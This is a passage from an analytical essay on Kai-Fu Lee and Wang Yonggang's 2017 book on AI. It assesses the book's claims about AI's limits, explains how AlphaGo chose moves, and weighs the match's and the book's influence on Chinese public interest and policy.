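The list of AI's limits that Xing reports from the book was close to expert opinion. In 2016 the Tsinghua computer scientist Deng Zhidong told 科技导报 that AI was approaching human level in perception, that human-like cognition was still a hard research problem, and that creative intelligence was a still higher stage. Xing says the chapter is about what AI "cannot possibly achieve". The list was reasonable if Lee and Wang meant only the AI of 2017, but they had no good argument that these limits were permanent, and the first no longer holds.

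That item was logical deduction and abstraction across different fields. In *What AI Still Can't Do*, Dörfler (2021) returned to Herbert Simon's 1957 forecast that AI would discover and prove an important theorem within ten years, and still judged it "nowhere near". Understanding AI (November 2026) reported in "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem" that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, that month after working on it with Claude. Software checked every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities (November 2026) certified the result in "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis".

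Alpöge describes guiding the approach until Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, "Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis", November 2026), so that proof alone leaves some doubt about how much the AI could do by itself. Anthropic's "A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT" (October 2026) leaves less doubt. It reports that a Claude model, with no human input, found the core of an algorithm that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption about the difficulty of logic problems. Deduction is no longer beyond AI, and these two results come from different areas of mathematics. But "across different fields" could also mean carrying an idea from one part of ordinary life to another, as the crow did with its traffic lights, and theorems are a poor test of that ability.

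Imagination and aesthetic judgement are harder to assess because people disagree about what would count. The book's blurb already described AI attempting writing and painting. In September 2026, on the day of its public release, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote the text and drew the diagrams for 上海交通大学's *Hello, AI* (2026), a Chinese introduction to AI for general readers. Another AI made the illustrations, and the professor who teaches the course reviewed the work. So a program can now write the same kind of book as Lee and Wang's. This will not persuade someone who thinks imagination requires an inner life, and writing a competent textbook does not prove that a program has good taste.

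Lee's later lists of what sets people apart from AI still include emotion, but partly for a different reason. In 2023 Lee still said that AI could not fully copy creativity, strategic thinking, common sense across fields, self-awareness, empathy or love. In a 2025 interview with People's Daily, Lee listed relationships, trust, empathy and love as what separates people from AI. In August 2026 Lee told reporters that AI would have the upper hand in every field involving data, and placed human value in intuition, emotional connection and dealing with other people, according to Beijing Daily. The newer lists are partly about what people want from each other, not only about what AI can't do. A patient may prefer a human nurse to a machine that responds equally well.

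Self-consciousness remains the most disputed item. According to 环球网 (2017), Lee thought in June 2017 that AI would not become self-aware for hundreds of years, if ever. Programs can describe themselves fluently, but they learned to write from people who describe themselves, so their statements are weak evidence either way. Philosophers and scientists have not agreed on a test for consciousness, so there is no accepted way to check Lee's estimate.

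## AlphaGo, the Chinese public and the book's influence

Researchers could date the third wave of AI from the 2012 ImageNet contest, but most people in China noticed it in March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go by four games to one. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie of China, the world's top-ranked player, by three games to none in Wuzhen, near Shanghai.

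It is unconfirmed what the book says AlphaGo changed, and its blurb does not mention the program. Goodreads gives 1 May 2017 as the publication date, and its only reader review dates from 25 May, the day of Ke Jie's second game against AlphaGo. Unless a later printing added that match, Lee and Wang's account must be based on the games of 2016 and a series of fast online games around New Year 2017. In the online games, an unknown player called Master beat leading Chinese, Japanese and Korean professionals, and its operators then admitted that it was a new version of AlphaGo. 付, 王 and colleagues (2017), reporters for a Xinhua newspaper, counted 60 wins and wrote that the wins had made AI a hot topic again.

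### How AlphaGo chose a move

A Go player has about 250 legal moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 150 turns, so there are roughly 250¹⁵⁰ possible games. The General Problem Solver failed because of the same explosive growth. Yu Kai, a Chinese deep-learning researcher, told 科技导报 in 2016 that Go is also difficult because one wrong move can lose the game while hardly changing the board, so two positions that look alike may have opposite results.

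AlphaGo used two deep networks to reduce the work. The policy network gave every legal move a probability, so that the program could concentrate on a few. The value network estimated who would win from a given position. The Taiwanese magazine 科學人 (2016) explains that the program first learned to predict the next move from about 30 million moves by strong players on an internet Go server. It still had trouble beating a 2-dan player at that point, several ranks below Lee Sedol. It then played against itself, raising the scores of moves from games it won and lowering those from games it lost. The value network learned from positions in its self-play games.

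During a match, a search combined the two networks. It explored possible continuations many thousands of times, and at each step it followed the move with the highest score. In simplified form,

score = *Q* + *P* × √*N* / (1 + *n*).

*Q* is the average chance of winning that the search has found so far for that move, *P* is the policy network's probability for the move, *n* is how often the search has tried it, and *N* is the total number of tries for all moves. The second term favours moves that the policy network rates highly, but it shrinks as the search tries them. Whenever the search reached a new position, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a quick play-out to the end of the game, then used this average to update *Q* for the moves that had led there. When the search ended, AlphaGo played the move it had tried most often.

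Suppose the search has made 100 tries (the numbers are invented). Move A has *P* = 0.5, 80 tries and *Q* = 0.52, so its score is 0.52 + 0.5 × 10/81, or about 0.58. Move B has *P* = 0.1, 20 tries and *Q* = 0.60, so its score is 0.60 + 0.1 × 10/21, or about 0.65. The next try goes to B, although the policy network rated A five times as likely. The search can thus override the policy network's initial estimate. In the second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played move 37, which Google calculated a human would have chosen one time in 10,000. Lee Sedol found an equally improbable move in the fourth game and won that game.

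Deng Zhidong, the Tsinghua computer scientist, told 科技导报 that the victory was still based on big data from tens of millions of games. But AlphaGo had played nearly all of those games against itself, so nobody had to collect them, and it also used tree search, which is much older than deep learning. AlphaGo is therefore weak support for "deep learning + big data", and even weaker support for Lee's later argument that the largest market produces the best AI, since DeepMind needed no customer data.

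Lee writes about game programs, as he does about speech, from experience. He recalls that in 1986 he created the first program to defeat a member of the world championship team at Othello, a simpler game than Go, played on an eight-by-eight board. He developed it with Sanjoy Mahajan, whom his account doesn't mention, and the two later had it learn from recorded games how to judge a position.

### The match China watched and the match it could not

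Lee's *AI Superpowers* (2018) is about the rivalry between China and the United States and was written for readers in both countries. Its first chapter is called "China's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957 and led to the creation of NASA. Lee opens with Ke Jie slumped in a chair in Wuzhen, and later describes him wiping away tears as the public expresses its sympathy. Most people in China could not watch the match live.

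Chinese censors blocked the online broadcast of the first game, Mcdonald (2017) reported for the Associated Press in *China blocks online broadcast of computer go match*. Television did not cover the game, and newspapers carried only brief reports that did not mention Google, which had closed its Chinese search engine in 2010 in a dispute over censorship and hacking. Yet some 200 reporters followed the game in Wuzhen, according to Caixin Global (2017), and Sixth Tone reported that fans found channels that copied the moves onto virtual boards. The result became known, but it was much less of a surprise than Lee Sedol's defeat, because Ke Jie had already lost to Master. A preview in 科技导报, *AlphaGo“出关”，新一轮人机对战来袭* (2017), observed in April that the public seemed to be betting on the machine.

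The 2016 match fits the comparison with Sputnik much better, and Lee dates China's AI "fever" from it. The size of its audience is less certain. Lee puts it at more than 280 million Chinese viewers. Google's figure, which Mcdonald quotes, was 60 million people watching online in China, and Google's report just after the match mentioned only tens of millions watching live streams. China had about 730 million internet users at the end of 2016, so 60 million would be 8% of them and 280 million 38%. Lee may be counting television or repeated views, but he cites no source in the passage. The lower figure is safer, and still very large for a board game. Google also reported 200 million page views for the match's hashtag on Weibo, the Chinese social network, though one person can account for many page views.

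Search records are better evidence than audience figures of whether people stayed interested in AI. Chen Yubo's team at Tsinghua University (2018) worked with Baidu on its search data from 2014 to 2017 and divided public awareness of AI into basic, specialist and technical levels. Basic and specialist awareness began to rise rapidly after March 2016, which the team attributes to AlphaGo's victory. Technical awareness began to rise rapidly only in March 2017, as did demand for AI in particular industries. Interest in applying the technology grew throughout the period.

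Baidu sells AI, so it had reason to welcome a finding that the country was ready for it. But other evidence supports the timing of the first rise. AI came seventh in a list of Baidu's top search terms of 2016, and Sixth Tone called AlphaGo the year's most eye-catching AI story in China. AI Futures' *Was AlphaGo Asia's "Sputnik Moment"?* compared search interest around the world and traced East Asia's unusual curiosity about AI to the match. Nine days after the last game, a televised debate at the Boao Forum, China's annual gathering of political and business leaders, opened with AlphaGo and moved on to whether computers could become self-aware, according to the forum's summary (2016).

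So the claim of a turning point holds for public curiosity, which jumped in March 2016. It is weaker for business, where the jump came in March 2017. The premier's annual report to the legislature first mentioned AI that same month, which may have mattered more to companies than AlphaGo did. Both jumps came before the Ke Jie match and the book's publication in May 2017, so neither event can have started them.

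### Officials were already writing plans

Lee notes that the central government issued an ambitious AI plan less than two months after Ke Jie's last game. The dates are right, but they make it less likely that the match prompted the plan. The State Council, China's cabinet, released the plan on 20 July, but DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) dates its completion to 8 July, six weeks after the match. Officials could hardly have started such a broad plan in June. It sets goals for research, industry, law and ethics in three stages, with the core AI industry growing from more than 150 billion yuan in 2020 to more than a trillion in 2030, when China is to be the world's main centre of AI innovation.

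By 2017, the Chinese government had been working on AI for two years. The State Council's "Internet Plus" guidance of July 2015 included AI among 11 priority fields, three months before AlphaGo played its first professional, the European champion Fan Hui. In spring 2016, 科技导报 reported that a ministry plan of December 2015 had also listed AI among these fields, and that the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, and other departments were hurrying to draft a three-year AI programme. The programme came out later in 2016, and the State Council's plan of 2017 lists it among the foundations on which China could build.

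In that plan, the government also explains why it wanted to act, citing the AI strategies of other developed countries, national security, slower economic growth and an ageing population, but not AlphaGo. Governments do not always admit what alarmed them, and the matches may have helped officials who wanted more money for AI. Reuters' *Google AI Just Beat a Chinese Master in the Ancient Game* (2017) reports that Chinese officials were in the audience for Ke Jie's first game. This would mean that AlphaGo at most sped up the government's action, a smaller role than Sputnik had in the founding of NASA.

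Lee's evidence on investors has a similar problem. He writes that by 2017 they "had already responded to that call", meaning the July plan, and accounted for 48% of the world's venture funding for AI. Some of that money must have come before the plan. In January 2017, several investors told 付 and colleagues that an AI strategy had replaced a mobile strategy as the compulsory exam question for start-ups. The resulting article also quotes Lee on China's advantages in AI, which were talent, market and local knowledge, so his case to investors appeared in the newspapers four months before the book went on sale.

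### How much influence did the book have?

Lee and Wang were also late in presenting AlphaGo as a turning point. Jerry Kaplan's *Humans Need Not Apply*, an American book on AI and jobs, appeared in Chinese in April 2016, a month after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, with a preface by Kai-Fu Lee. 刘志远, reviewing it in 科技导报 that summer, wrote that AlphaGo's victory marked the arrival of the AI era, and described the field's sixty years as an outburst, a winter and then wild growth. Chinese readers could therefore have read the outline of the history a year before Lee and Wang's book.

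There is little good direct evidence of the 2017 book's readership. On Goodreads it has 41 ratings, averaging 3.8 out of 5, and one review, whose writer asks whether an AI from the future wrote the book. Few readers in China use the site. Ratings on Douban, where Chinese readers discuss books, would be much better evidence, as would sales, printings, prizes, course lists and citations, but no reliable figures for these have been found. China Daily published a friendly article about the book in 2017. A year later, in an article on *AI Superpowers*, Xing called the 2017 book the "previous title" and the new one a good follow-up to it. *AI Superpowers* was by then on the bestseller lists of The New York Times, The Wall Street Journal and Amazon China.

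Lee's fame makes the book's own effect even harder to isolate. The Chinese University of Hong Kong's *Newsletter No. 536* credits him with 50 million social media followers and describes a talk that filled a hall with more than a thousand people. Many people who repeated Lee's views must have got them from posts, speeches or interviews. Even the book's rule that AI will take over jobs needing less than five seconds of thought is an unreliable marker of its influence, because the AI researcher Andrew Ng had published a similar one-second rule in 2016.

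*Intelligence Revolution*, by Baidu's founder Li Yanhong (Robin Li), raises the same difficulty. Xing found its picture of the future similar to Lee and Wang's but more detailed. The book called for deeper AI research at the national level and proposed using AI against child trafficking and traffic jams. In March 2017, Li put these proposals to the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, the country's top advisory body. He was a member, so he could reach officials without their reading his book. If either Li or Lee influenced policy, he probably did so in person.

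*人工智能* probably played a modest role. It gave a large audience that already trusted Lee a readable version of widely circulated ideas, after a year of growing curiosity about AI.

### Four waves without a winter

*AI Superpowers* has a chapter on Lee's four application waves. In the Hong Kong talk Lee gave each of them a starting date.

| Application wave | Start | What AI does in it |
|---|---|---|
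| Internet AI | 1998 | Predicts what customers will want to buy |
| Business AI | 2004 | Helps banks, insurers and hospitals make decisions from their records |
| Perception AI | 2011 | Sees, hears and speaks |
| Autonomous AI | 2015 | Responds to its surroundings, moves and handles objects |

All four waves begin after the second AI winter, even if that winter is dated as lasting until 1993. None has an end, and no loss of funding separates one from the next. Amazon, for example, kept recommending books after banks began to use AI. A reader who took the four waves for the history of the field would conclude that AI had only ever advanced.

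The newsletter's summary wrongly presents deep learning as the cause of all four waves, though the error may be Lee's. The first two waves started before deep learning's revival in 2006, and Amazon's early recommendations came from comparing customers' purchases, without deep networks. AlphaGo has no obvious place in the scheme, since it served no customers.

### Lee's later histories

The opening of *AI Superpowers* similarly makes AI's past look smoother than it was, describing "slow but steady progress for decades" before a sudden acceleration. Later in the chapter, Lee does describe AI winters, in a short history that divides researchers into those who wrote rules and those who built neural networks. Statistical speech recognition, Lee's own method, again fits neither group well.

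Lee's starting point has since moved forward. The 2023 talk on AI 2.0 began with networks for computer vision, according to Sinovation Ventures. In March 2025 Lee told Bloomberg that China had been through its own "DeepSeek moment", according to his company 01.AI (2025). The phrase refers to the Chinese firm whose cheap and capable models had startled the industry that January. The program that impressed China in 2017 had come from Google, but this time Chinese models had American investors talking about Sputnik.

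Lee's book of August 2026, *AI未来已来* ("The AI Future Is Here"), offers advice to chief executives, organisations and individuals. In an article about it for People's Daily (2026), Lee compares AI with steam power, electricity and the internet, and argues that it will matter more than any of them because it strengthens the brain instead of the hand. His milestone is ChatGPT, which by his count reached ordinary households in two months, against ten years for the internet and about eighty for the telephone. Lee does not mention AlphaGo or the AI winters in the article. The publisher's description of *AI Native*, an English book by Lee (2026) that followed in September, goes back only two years, to agents that could do six minutes of an expert's work. AlphaGo still appears in other people's histories. The recent primer from 清华大学出版社, for example, uses the match of May 2017 as its step between Deep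 Blue and GPT.

One lesson of the older history remains in the People's Daily article, which begins with the saying that people overestimate technology in the short term and underestimate it in the long term. Lee cites a McKinsey survey in which nearly nine in ten companies used AI but only 39% had gained a substantial financial return. Disappointing returns also helped end the expert-system boom. Lee blames the companies for adding AI tools to old ways of working and recommends that they reorganise around AI. He may be right, but owners of expert systems were also told that they needed to commit more fully.
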